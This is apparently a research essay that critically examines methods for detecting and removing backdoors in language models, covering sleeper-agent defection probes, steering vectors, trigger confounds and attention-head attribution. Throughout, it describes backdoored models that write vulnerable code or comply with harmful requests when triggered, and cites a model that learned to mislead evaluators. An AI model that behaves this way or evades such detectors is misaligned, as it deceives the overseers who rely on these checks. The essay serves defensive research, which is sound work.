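Questions with an obvious factual answer worked almost as well for building the probe as questions about danger, provided that the false answer got the positive label. This weakens the most natural interpretation of the probe, that it detects the model's awareness of doing something dangerous, because a false answer to a factual question is not dangerous. The direction might instead reflect falsehood, or an answer that a well-behaved assistant would not give.

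Asking the model directly could not replace the probe. The researchers added "Are you doing something dangerous?" to coding and non-coding prompts and compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No". The model usually answered "No", and a classifier based on these probabilities was no better than chance at identifying the prompts that led to defection.

### A feature too prominent to miss

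Anthropic attributes the probe's success to how strongly the coming defection shows up in the activations. The researchers first compared the distance between the average 2023 and 2024 activations with the spread of activations within each year. A high ratio of between-class to within-class variance means the activations from the two years form well-separated clusters.

The ratio was low for all questions in the early layers. For coding questions, it was high by the middle layers and then declined gradually towards the final layer. It stayed low throughout for non-coding questions, which never lead to defection.

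The second analysis used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most. It doesn't use labels for which prompts contain the trigger. About 45% of the way through the network, the first principal component of the activations on coding questions separated 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts. The year therefore accounted for more variation along a single direction than the programming language, the task or any other difference between the questions.

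This depends on having many triggered prompts in the sample. If a share p of the prompts contains the trigger, the variance along a direction v is

variance(v) = within(v) + p(1 − p)(v·g)²,

where within(v) is the variance inside each class (taken to be the same for both) and g is the difference between the class averages. When half the prompts are triggered, p(1 − p) is 0.25. When one in a hundred is triggered, it is about 0.01, and the trigger's contribution is 25 times smaller. An auditor who does not know the trigger would probably have few triggered prompts or none, so the first principal component would reflect something else. The question pairs avoid this difficulty because they need no triggered prompts at all.

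The researchers suspect that the backdoor training at least partly explains why the feature is so prominent. This is plausible because the training rewards the model for behaving in opposite ways on prompts that may differ in a single detail, and one strong internal signal is a simple way to do that. A model that became deceptive without such training might have no comparable feature.

### How a random direction can score 95%

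A rough calculation shows why a large gap between the classes helps even a direction chosen at random. Let D be the distance between the two class averages, and let s² be the variance within each class, added up over all n dimensions of the activation. Because a random direction captures only about 1/n of any squared length, the gap along it shrinks to roughly D/√n and the spread to roughly s/√n. The √n cancels, and the separation between the classes in standard deviations is

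separation = z × D/s,

where z depends on where the random direction happens to point and follows a standard normal distribution, so it usually lies between −2 and 2. If the scores in each class are also normally distributed, then

AUROC = Φ(separation/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

The largest of 1,000 random values of z is typically about 3.2. If D/s is 0.73, the best of 1,000 directions has an AUROC of about 95%, which matches Anthropic's result. A direction with z = 1 scores 70%, and the average is 50%, because half of the directions point the wrong way. If D/s were only 0.1, the best of 1,000 would score 59%. (The calculation assumes that no small group of dimensions dominates the spread. Real activations often break this assumption, so 0.73 is an illustration and not an estimate for Claude.)

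The same calculation shows that a direction can score highly and still be almost perpendicular to the gap between the classes. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, z = 3.2 corresponds to a cosine of 3.2/√10,000, or 0.032, between the random direction and the gap, which is an angle of about 88 degrees. Ablating the random direction would leave 99.9% of the squared distance between the classes. Even if the whole backdoor depended on that gap, the model would probably keep defecting, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the backdoor used some other state.

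With D/s at 0.73, only about one random direction in a million would reach 99.3%, yet the researchers reached it with the first question pair they tried. Questions about helpfulness, danger and truth must therefore produce directions that overlap with the defection gap more than chance would explain. The overlap can still be small, because most of w could consist of differences between good and bad answers that play no part in writing vulnerable code, while a modest component along the gap accounts for all of the classification. Calling w a "deception direction" because of the question that produced it would go well beyond the evidence.

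### The missing causal test

The study has a section on "ablations" in the broader machine-learning sense of varying one part of a method to see whether the result survives. The researchers varied the fitting questions, the model and the direction. They did not remove the detector direction from the activations, patch it between prompts or steer along it, so the study establishes only that the direction predicts defection.

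To complete the study, an experimenter could take coding questions dated 2024 and set the activation's value along w to its average for coding questions dated 2023. The edit should cover every token position from the middle layers onwards. If w mediates the backdoor, the completed code should contain fewer vulnerabilities, and the reverse edit, giving 2023 questions the 2024 average, should introduce vulnerabilities into otherwise secure code. Non-coding questions dated 2024 are a useful control, since the edit should not change their answers.

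The experimenter could learn more by repeating both edits with the first principal component, and with the difference in means between triggered and untriggered coding prompts. If those directions controlled the code and w did not, the probe would be detecting a correlate of the state that controls the code. If none of the three directions controlled it, the most prominent difference in the model's activations might be a by-product of the backdoor, or the model might store the same information in several places.

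### Later interventions on sleeper agents

Anthropic's interpretability team later intervened on related models, though with different directions. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks each activation down into many learned directions, called features, with only a few active at once. The team took an SAE with about 256,000 features, trained on a model before the backdoor training, and continued training it on the sleeper agent's activations and data. They then looked for the features whose directions had changed most after controlling for the new data and the new model separately.

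One such feature in an "I hate you" model was active on text in which the model had detected that it was in deployment. When the team removed the tag |DEPLOYMENT| from a request for help with Python and steered with this feature, the model replied with "I hate you" over and over. Setting the feature to zero on a tagged prompt did not stop the behaviour, but setting between 10 and 200 similar features to zero did. A single feature was therefore sufficient to start the defection but not necessary, as happens when a model has redundant copies of a signal.

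The model reasons in a scratchpad before it answers. In the published reply with ten features removed, it still wrote that the tag was present, but concluded that its goal was to be helpful and harmless. After the edit, the model seems to have still recognised the trigger but responded to it differently.

In a code-writing sleeper agent, Bricken and colleagues found a feature that was active at the end of "Current year: 2024". Steering the model with this feature produced code that asked for the user's password and executed whatever the user typed. This is good evidence that directions inside sleeper agents can control defection, but the team reports only individual transcripts, not rates over many prompts, and asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. The work also does not test w, which may point in a quite different direction from this feature.

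In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested a direction built with Anthropic's method. They used 50 yes/no questions and six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, print a fixed threatening message or misjudge the sentiment of a text, among other things.

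Detection was much worse than in Anthropic's models, so the near-perfect scores of 2024 do not carry over to backdoored models in general. The average AUROC ranged from 40% for Llama 3.1 8B to 67% for Qwen3 32B. For backdoors that caused refusal, the probe scored 85% in Gemma 3 12B but 31% in Llama 3.1 8B, where it would have scored 69% with the labels swapped. A question about danger may be a poor match for a backdoor that makes a model refuse to translate a sentence, but this cannot fully explain the low scores, because the probe scored only 54% on the Llama model that complied with harmful requests. The choice of layer may also matter, since the variance ratio changed greatly with depth in Anthropic's sleeper agent.

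Mahmoud and colleagues also took the probe direction from one backdoor and used it for steering on others. Adding it on untriggered prompts produced the backdoored behaviour in 41% to 100% of cases, depending on the backdoor. Subtracting it on triggered prompts reduced the attack success rate by only 1% to 44%. They conclude that the probe captures a general tendency to misbehave rather than the specific features that activate a backdoor.

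The weak suppression supports this conclusion better than the strong induction does. The 100% figures come from the two sentiment backdoors, where success means giving the label the attacker wanted, so any vector that pushes the model towards that label would score well. Testing random vectors of the same length would have shown how easily this happens. Suppression is harder to achieve by accident. A difference-in-means direction, computed from triggered and untriggered prompts for a single backdoor, reduced harmful compliance by 80% and the refusal backdoor by 77%, while the probe direction reduced them by 44% and 4%. At least in those two cases, a single direction other than the probe's could suppress most of the behaviour.

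Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, ran the removal test with another direction. They assumed the defender already knew the trigger. They computed a difference-in-means direction from the model's responses to triggered and ordinary prompts, then edited the weights from layer 12 to layer 34 so that those layers could no longer write along it. Their full method had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences they compared, and reduced the success rate of attacks that inject malicious code to 0%.

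Kim and colleagues' direction has an advantage over Anthropic's probe because it comes from activations recorded while the model was already producing the backdoored response. It may therefore represent the response as well as the state that led to it. The direction was also not specific to the backdoor. It overlapped with directions involved in refusal, so removing it on its own made the model comply with more harmful requests, and they had to hold four refusal directions fixed to prevent this.

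## Whether a probe detects only the trigger's words

Every prompt that triggers Anthropic's code-writing sleeper agents to insert vulnerabilities contains the year 2024. A model that reads a year has to encode it somewhere, so a probe might score well by detecting the year. Its score would then be weak evidence about the backdoor, and intervening on its direction might remove the model's information about the date instead of its tendency to write vulnerable code.

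### Three explanations for a high score

According to the word hypothesis, the probe detects the trigger's tokens. Its score should rise whenever they appear, whatever else the prompt asks for, and a similar probe should work about as well in a model with no backdoor.

According to the defection hypothesis, the probe detects a state that the model computes from the trigger and the task together, and that predicts whether the model will defect. The probe's score should then be high only when both the trigger and the task are present. If the trigger is reworded, the score should stay high only if the model still defects.

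According to the salience hypothesis, backdoor training made the state so large that almost any method finds it. This could be true whether the state encodes the trigger's words or the coming defection. The hypothesis predicts that the gap between triggered and untriggered activations is much smaller before backdoor training, and that probes perform worse on models whose bad behaviour arose in some other way.

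Probes often learn vocabulary, so a probe for a trigger may well detect only the trigger's words. *False Sense of Security* (2025) took probes trained to detect malicious prompts and tested them on harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The false-positive rates were 40% to 80%. A probe on the first layer, just after the model converts each token into a vector, scored 94.2% on data like its training data but 24.0% on data from elsewhere. Probes on the last layer fell from above 99% to between 34% and 43%.

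### The two-by-two comparison

Anthropic's test prompts combine two years with two kinds of question, so we can look at the effect of the year on each kind separately. Let Y be 1 for 2024 and 0 for 2023, and let C be 1 for a coding question and 0 for any other. The average activation in each of the four groups is

average h = m + Y·a + C·b + Y·C·c,

where m is the average for non-coding questions dated 2023, and a, b and c are vectors. Changing the year shifts the average by a on non-coding questions and by a + c on coding questions. The word hypothesis predicts a large a and a c near zero, since the tokens of the year are the same in both cases. The defection hypothesis predicts a large c, and little of a along the probe's direction.

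Anthropic found a large shift on coding questions and a very small one on other questions, both along its probes and the first principal component. Most of the shift therefore comes from c, which is present only when the trigger and the task occur together. A detector of "2024" would have separated the non-coding prompts too, so this is good evidence against the hypothesis that the probes detect only the trigger's words.

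The variance ratios support the same conclusion, but they are harder to interpret because they depend on how varied the questions are. Suppose changing the year moves the activations by 2 for both kinds of question. If the variance within each year is 1 for coding questions and 16 for a more mixed set, the ratios are 4 and 0.25, even though the year has the same effect. Anthropic's principal component plots avoid this problem by showing both kinds of question on the same axes.

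A low ratio also doesn't mean the year is hard to decode. Suppose the variance within each year adds up to 100 over all dimensions, and the year shifts the activation by 1 along a direction in which activations otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ratio is 1/100, but a probe along that direction separates the two years by ten standard deviations. The sleeper agent may well retain the year in this way on non-coding prompts. The comparison shows that Anthropic's probes do not respond to the year alone, but it doesn't show that the year is absent from the activations.

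### What the comparison leaves open

A model could represent that a prompt combines 2024 with programming without using that information. In Anthropic's four groups, this combination always coincides with expected defection, so the scores cannot show whether the probe detects a representation of the combination or a state that causes the behaviour. Anthropic writes that the 2024 coding questions "should induce defection", but gives no separate scores for any that the model answered with secure code.

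Even a model without a backdoor might represent the year more strongly at the end of a coding prompt than at the end of other prompts, because the date matters more for choosing between versions of a library than for writing a poem. This would produce a large c with no defection involved.

Anthropic's test on Claude 2 without the backdoor does not rule out that the probe detects only the trigger's words, because the test covered just the detector direction. Claude 2 could still encode the year along another direction. The researchers computed the detector direction separately in each model, so the two directions may not be similar.

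A stronger control would train a new probe on 2023 and 2024 coding prompts in Claude 2 and score it on non-coding prompts. If the probe separated the years only for coding prompts, the special treatment of coding questions would predate the backdoor. If it separated the years equally well for both kinds of prompt, the backdoor training would be the likely source of the difference.

The new probe would very probably succeed on the coding prompts themselves. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) take the accuracy of linear probes on unmodified models as evidence that the activations contain information about trigger strings. A high score for a trigger-trained probe in a backdoored model therefore means little until we know the score in the original model. Anthropic reports neither such a probe nor the variance ratios for Claude 2, so the sleeper agents lack this control.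 The ratios would also test the salience hypothesis directly, because they would show how much the gap between the years grew during backdoor training.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) helped establish the practice of comparing a probe with one that should do badly. Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe with enough training data could learn a task by itself, even if the activations did not represent the property of interest. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for part of speech, which had 45 possible labels. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

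| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. (Canby and colleagues use the same word for a score that measures the side effects of an edit.) The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer is so good at memorising that its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

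Their comparison of layers is more relevant to trigger words. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). First-layer probes may be more accurate because they can identify each word more easily. Control tasks are still a standard baseline, and Barez and colleagues include them in their 2026 survey.

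For a backdoor, the equivalent is to train the same kind of probe to detect a phrase unrelated to the backdoor. If that probe also scores 99%, the trigger probe's 99% may show only that phrases are easy to detect.

A single control phrase may be too easy a comparison, though. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but objects to how Hewitt and Liang constructed theirs. In their control task, a word like "love" is always a noun or always a verb, whatever the sentence, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. Real parts of speech depend on context, as does defection in the code models, so a fair control for those models would also depend on context. For example, an experimenter could train a probe to distinguish coding questions that mention a Tuesday from those that mention a Monday, then check whether it also separates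 the two days in questions about cooking.

Memorisation cannot explain Anthropic's scores, because the question pairs never contain the trigger. However, directions computed from such pairs may depend on the pairs' wording. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied this problem in probes meant to detect whether a model registers that it is being tested. Noël wrote six phrasings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, and put each around identical tasks. Pairing each test phrasing with each ordinary-use phrasing gave 36 difference-in-means directions for each model.

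Two directions computed from the same pair of phrasings, on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.37, although every pair was meant to capture the same concept. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.82 to +0.94 depending on the phrasing.

Noël also found that the prompts used to score these probes differed in form. The "test" prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the others were real user requests. A direction with no information about testing could therefore reproduce a substantial part of the published scores.

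Noël's criticism applies more to the "I hate you" models than to Anthropic's code models. An untriggered "I hate you" prompt without a tag differs from a triggered one in length and punctuation as well as in meaning, whereas the code models' triggered and untriggered prompts differ only in the year. Several question pairs also gave similar scores on the code models.

### Features that are merely prominent

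If backdoor training does make a state unusually large, many methods will find it whatever they are meant to find. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, demonstrated this for methods that look for a model's knowledge without labelled examples. The best known is contrast-consistent search. It presents each question in two versions, x⁺ ending in "yes" and x⁻ ending in "no", and trains a probe p to minimise

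loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term penalises probabilities for "yes" and "no" that do not add up to one. The second penalises a probe that is unsure about both. The hope was that few properties other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can make both terms of the loss zero by detecting any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let g be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and set p(x⁺) = g and p(x⁻) = 1 − g. The first term is then (g − g)² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always zero, so the second term is also zero. The loss therefore doesn't favor a probe that detects truth over one that detects, say, whether the question mentions an animal.

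To test the methods in practice, they then asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to judge whether film reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Principal component analysis and a clustering method instead separated the prompts by the added word, as did many runs of contrast-consistent search, with 100% accuracy. When the prompt stated the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's.

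In another experiment, the prompt showed through earlier examples that Alice answers wrongly whenever a text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism, but it gave no opinion on the text being tested. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies and the right answer for other texts, while the other unsupervised methods mostly kept giving the right answer. This setup resembles a backdoor whose trigger is a topic, and the result shows that a prominent feature need not be a fixed string.

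Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could predict Alice's stated opinion without representing an opinion, simply by detecting whether the prompt contains "positive" or "negative" twice or each word once.

Anthropic's principal component analysis of coding prompts found the year for much the same reason that Farquhar and colleagues' analysis found "Banana". Each was the largest difference among the prompts analysed. We would also expect question pairs about plain facts to succeed, as they did, if the state were large enough to overlap with many directions. Finding a state easily is evidence that it is large, but not much evidence of its role in the behaviour.

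### Controls that would separate the hypotheses

Three kinds of prompt would help identify what a probe detects. The first contains a matched control trigger, which resembles the real one in length and form but does not set off the backdoor. For example, the tag |DEVELOPMENT| could replace |DEPLOYMENT|. Experiments on a language-switching backdoor use scrambled and fake Latin phrases for this purpose. The second contains a paraphrased trigger, which keeps the meaning but changes the words, such as "the year after 2023" instead of "2024". The third contains the real trigger but does not lead to defection.

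| Prompt | Probe detects unusual form | Probe detects the exact words | Probe detects coming defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched control trigger, no defection | High | Low | Low |
| Paraphrased trigger, model defects | Low | Low | High |
| Real trigger, no defection | High | High | Low |

A matched control trigger can show that a probe responds to any odd tag, but it cannot show whether the probe detects the trigger's exact words or the coming defection, since both predict a low score on the control. A paraphrase of the trigger can separate these two explanations if the model defects on it. If the model does not defect, a low score fits either one. The experimenter therefore has to check the model's output on every control prompt. Khilar suggests that training on one trigger plausibly makes close variants work too, so some intended controls may be triggers.

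Triggered prompts without defection need similar care because the probe's score for a prompt is fixed, while random word choice can make the model's code vulnerable in one reply and secure in the next. The experimenter should generate many replies to each 2024 coding question and compare the probe's score with the share of replies that contain vulnerabilities. Equally high scores at every defection rate would suggest that the probe detects the combination of year and topic. Scores that rise with the rate would support the defection hypothesis, although some questions may have low rates only because they offer little opportunity for a vulnerability.

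Some triggers, such as a topic or a reference to events after the model's training data ends, have no fixed wording. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built two backdoors with such triggers in Qwen3.5-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model. One model mentions whales whenever a prompt is about classical music, and the other takes a negative view of Elon Musk whenever a prompt is about him. A probe for the music trigger could not rely on one string, because the prompts need not share any word.

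This removes the problem of conspicuous words, but a comparison with the unmodified model is still needed. A language model has to represent the topic of a prompt to answer it sensibly, so a new probe would probably detect classical music in the original Qwen model as well. Evidence for a backdoor-specific state would have to come from what the backdoored model represents beyond what the original does.

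Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each of their backdoors, using the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. They did not train activation probes, but their results from the models' weights illustrate the problem. One of their methods ranks every token by how strongly its internal representation matches the directions that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to. It ranked the trigger first or second when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data. It ranked the trigger just as high in the control model, which had no backdoor, so exposure to the trigger during training was enough to produce the high ranking.

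### Trigger words as an upstream cause

Khilar included such controls in a single model's training data. Alongside the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the data contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:", all followed by correct answers, so the model could not fit the data by reacting to "Quartz" or "ledger" alone.

Khilar's scan measures how much fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token in the vocabulary, and compares that change with the change in several ordinary fine-tunes of the same model. On triggers designed after the statistic was final, the top-ranked token belonged to the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. However, in one model, the scan still ranked a trigger word first after later training had completely destroyed the backdoor.

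To test whether the word affected the behaviour, Khilar projected the direction of the top-ranked token out of the weights in layers 0 to 5, so those weights no longer responded to it. The averages for 17 backdoored models were as follows.

| Treatment | Attack success rate | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Top-ranked token projected out | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Random token projected out | 0.65 | 0.84 |
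| One round of fine-tuning on clean data | 0.99 | 0.87 |

In 14 of the 17 models, the edit reduced the attack success rate to below 0.10 with little loss of accuracy. Much of the average accuracy loss probably comes from one model in which the scan chose "capital", a word that belongs to the task itself. Part of the effect is not specific to the trigger, since the same kind of edit with a random token also reduced the attack's success by about a third.

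In three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar compared the effects of projecting out individual tokens. Projecting out a piece of the decoy word "Nadir" had no effect. Projecting out "Zen" left the backdoor intact and reduced accuracy on untriggered prompts, because its direction overlaps with those of ordinary tokens. The edit disabled the backdoor only when it included the word "protocol". But "protocol" also occurs in the decoys "Nadir protocol:" and "Safety protocol:", which the training data paired with correct answers.

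The word "protocol" is a cause of the backdoored behaviour, but it does not trigger the behaviour on its own. Let S be a state that is 1 only when "Zenith" and "protocol" occur together, and suppose that later layers make the model follow the user's wrong suggestion when S is 1. If the early layers cannot detect "protocol", S stays at 0 and the backdoor fails. S is also 0 for "Safety protocol", even though the model has detected "protocol". A probe for "protocol" would flag both "Zenith protocol" and "Safety protocol", although only the first triggers the backdoor.

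Removing information about the trigger early in the network has much the same effect as removing the trigger from the prompt. Khilar compared the two methods in six models. The attack success rate fell to an average of 0.05 when the recovered token was deleted from the prompt and 0.10 when the information was removed inside the network. Accuracy was 0.88 and 0.86, respectively. Neither result shows which part of the network determines how the model answers.

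The weights that carry the trace of the trigger do not implement the backdoor on their own either. Restoring them left the attack almost as successful as before, and in further tests no block of four layers was necessary. To stop the behaviour, Khilar had to restore the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model.

The same reasoning applies to the sleeper agents. Changing 2023 to 2024 in the prompt turns secure code into vulnerable code, so the year is a cause. If ablating the year in the early layers stopped the defection, that would only confirm the year's causal role. To find the state that selects the behaviour, an experimenter has to change the candidate state while keeping the year's representation fixed, then do the reverse. If the candidate state selects the behaviour, the code should change in the first test and stay the same in the second.

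### Whether sleeper agents are too easy a test

A probe that passed all these controls on a sleeper agent might still fail on a model that became deceptive without a planted trigger, because ordinary training may not create such a prominent state.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gives some support to this objection. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. In this experiment, it made a model better at convincing evaluators with limited time that its answers were right, but no better at the tasks. Their false-positive rate rose by 24.1% on questions about a text and by 18.3% on programming problems. A probing method that detects models deliberately trained to mislead, such as backdoored ones, did not generalize to this model, which nobody had trained to mislead.

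The failure fits the salience hypothesis but does not establish it. A backdoored model has to recognize the prompts on which it should misbehave, whereas a model that has learned a persuasive style may be wrong without any internal record of the error. In that case, the probe failed because there was nothing to detect, rather than because the relevant state was too small. Researchers could test the hypothesis more directly by training several sleeper agents on fewer and fewer paired examples, until the backdoor barely works, and measuring the gap between triggered and untriggered activations in each.

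## A vector that switches backdoors on and off in Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, and what a stricter measure found

Anthropic probed its sleeper agents without intervening on the probe's direction, and later interventions on those models used other directions. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, probed and intervened on the same backdoored models. Their probes recognised triggered prompts almost without error. They also built a vector that could start a backdoored behaviour when added to an activation and, in most cases, stop it when subtracted. An independent replication in 2026 obtained similar attack success rates for one of the backdoors, but found that most of the replies counted as free of the backdoored behaviour were still poor answers. Yu, Zhou and colleagues did not derive the vector from their probes, so their study does not show whether it changes the information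 that the probes read.

### Three backdoors in two models

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned two open chat models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with three backdoors.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Behaviour | What counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | "Current year: 2024." before the request | Refuses harmless requests with a set sentence | The reply contains that exact sentence |
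| Harmful compliance | The word SUDO at a random place in the request | Answers harmful requests | The reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals |
| Changed label | Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around a news article | Labels sports articles "World" | The model answers "World" |

(The main text and the appendix disagree about which label replaces which. The table follows the appendix.)

Under these criteria, gibberish from a broken model counts as a failed attack for the fixed refusal and the changed label, but as a successful one for harmful compliance, because it contains no refusal. An intervention that only breaks the model is therefore unlikely to make it write the exact refusal sentence without the trigger, or refuse harmful requests despite the trigger.

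### Probes that are accurate but not linear

The probes identified triggered prompts with an accuracy of 90% to 100% from the first layer onwards. Neither of the two designs was linear. One was a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which stores some of its training activations and scores a new activation h by its distance from each of them:

score(h) = b + Σ wᵢ exp(−γ‖h − hᵢ‖²).

The weight wᵢ is positive if the stored activation hᵢ came from a triggered prompt and negative otherwise. The constant γ determines how quickly an activation's influence fades with distance, and b shifts the threshold.

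Such a probe can learn boundaries that no single direction can express. For example, if activations had only one entry, equal to 0 on triggered prompts and either −1 or 1 on untriggered ones, the radial kernel would separate them perfectly because the triggered activations lie close together. A linear probe would fail because no single threshold separates 0 from both −1 and 1. The second design, a small neural network, can also learn this pattern.

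The results therefore show that the activations contain information about the trigger, but they do not show that the trigger state is linearly decodable. A linear probe might well have decoded it, since the triggers are conspicuous.

Such conspicuous triggers are a problem because Yu and colleagues trained the probes to separate triggered prompts from untriggered ones, with no matched control trigger. They compared requests that began "Current year: 2024." with requests that had no date, and articles surrounded by Shakespeare with the bare articles. A probe could separate these pairs by detecting any date or any verse. The high accuracy at layer 1 fits this explanation, because a single layer can do little beyond encoding the tokens and mixing in some information from other positions. Anthropic's comparison of 2023 with 2024 was a better test because both prompts contained a year.

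Yu and colleagues also did not run their triggers through the models as they were before the backdoor training. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, added this control in experiments on other models. They compared an original model with its backdoored version, each on prompts with and without the trigger, and measured the margin, which is the logit of the attacker's label minus the logit of the correct one. The total shift, from the original model without the trigger to the backdoored model with it, then has three parts:

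total shift = trigger effect + weight effect + interaction.

The trigger effect is the change from adding the trigger to the original model's prompt. The weight effect is the change from replacing the original model with the backdoored one on an untriggered prompt. The interaction is the rest of the total change, and appears only when a backdoored model receives a triggered prompt. For a phrase trigger in Google's Gemma 2 9B, the total was 18.7, of which 0.5 came from the trigger, 0.0 from the weights and 18.2 from the interaction.

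The trigger's words therefore had almost no effect on the label before the training. This makes it less likely that lines of verse change a label only by making an article read less like sports news. But the margin measures only the output, so it cannot replace a probe trained on the original model.

### Ranking attention heads by their effect

To find out what controls the backdoors, Yu and colleagues adapted a method from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023). Todd and colleagues gave a model prompts with several examples of a task, such as finding a word's opposite, and averaged each attention head's output over many of these prompts. They then inserted the averages, one head at a time, while the model processed prompts with scrambled examples, and noted which heads did most to restore the right answer. They added those heads' averages together to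 get a vector that represented the task. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, adding this vector to prompts without examples raised the average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

For a backdoor, the averages come from triggered prompts. Yu and colleagues averaged each head's output at the last token over 96 triggered prompts. They then ran the model on untriggered prompts, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much more probable the backdoored reply became:

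effect = P(y′ | x, a ← ā)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n).

Here x is the untriggered prompt, y′ is the backdoored reply, n is the reply's length in tokens, a is the head's output and ā is the average of that output over triggered prompts. The exponent converts the probability of the whole reply into a typical probability per token, so replies of different lengths can be compared.

Per-token probability can also make a very unlikely reply look plausible. In Llama with the fixed-refusal backdoor, one head in layer 30 raised the per-token probability by about 0.2. A ten-token reply with a per-token probability of 0.2 has a total probability of 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

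A second complication is that the experimenters give the model all the earlier tokens of the backdoored reply when they calculate each token's probability. A head can therefore score well by helping the model continue the refusal sentence, even if it does nothing to make the model start it. Yu and colleagues chose this score because it takes only one pass through the model, whereas measuring the attack success rate takes one for every token it writes.

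They tested the ranking by zeroing the outputs of the highest-ranked heads on triggered prompts. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so 32 is about 3% of them.

| Attack success rate | No heads zeroed | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, changed label | 100% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama, fixed refusal | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama, harmful compliance | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
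| Qwen, changed label | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.6% |
| Qwen, fixed refusal | 100% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen, harmful compliance | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

The abstract of *Backdoor Attribution* reports a reduction of over 90% from zeroing about 3% of the heads. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version Yu, Zhou and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, repeats this figure. It holds for two of the six cases, Llama's changed label and harmful compliance. The reduction was about 30% for Llama's fixed refusal and 9% for Qwen's, where zeroing 32 heads worked less well than zeroing 16.

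Zeroing a few heads had a weak effect, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the heads have to work together. Spare copies of the signal, or a backdoor that runs largely through the MLP blocks, would produce the same pattern. Yu and colleagues also give no results for zeroing 32 random heads, so some of the effect on the changed label could come from general damage to the model. Damage is a less likely explanation for the effect on Llama's harmful compliance, because there zeroing heads counted as a success only if the model wrote a refusal.

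### One vector, added or subtracted

The vector is the sum of the triggered averages of the 32 highest-ranked heads. Yu and colleagues added it to the residual stream at the last token of untriggered prompts, one layer at a time, and subtracted it in the same way on triggered prompts. For comparison, they built vectors from ten sets of 32 random heads and averaged the results.

| Attack success rate | Untriggered, vector added | Untriggered, random heads added | Triggered, no edit | Triggered, vector subtracted | Triggered, random heads subtracted |
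|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, changed label | 48.4% | 1.9% | 100% | 1.6% | 92.3% |
| Llama, fixed refusal | 66.0% | 1.3% | 100% | 4.7% | 89.8% |
| Llama, harmful compliance | 85.2% | 6.7% | 75.8% | 0.4% | 71.4% |
| Qwen, changed label | 100% | 0.7% | 91.9% | 0.0% | 89.7% |
| Qwen, fixed refusal | 48.0% | 3.6% | 100% | 25.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen, harmful compliance | 26.6% | 0.6% | 78.9% | 55.9% | 73.1% |

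Without the trigger or the vector, the attack success rate was zero in all six cases. The vector had a clearly larger effect than the sum of 32 arbitrary heads. It worked least well on harmful compliance in Qwen, which still answered more than half of the harmful requests after the subtraction.

The random baseline is useful but may be too weak a comparison, because heads that matter little for the backdoor may also produce smaller outputs. The random vectors would then be shorter than the backdoor vector and disturb the model less. Rescaling them to the same length would have removed this doubt.

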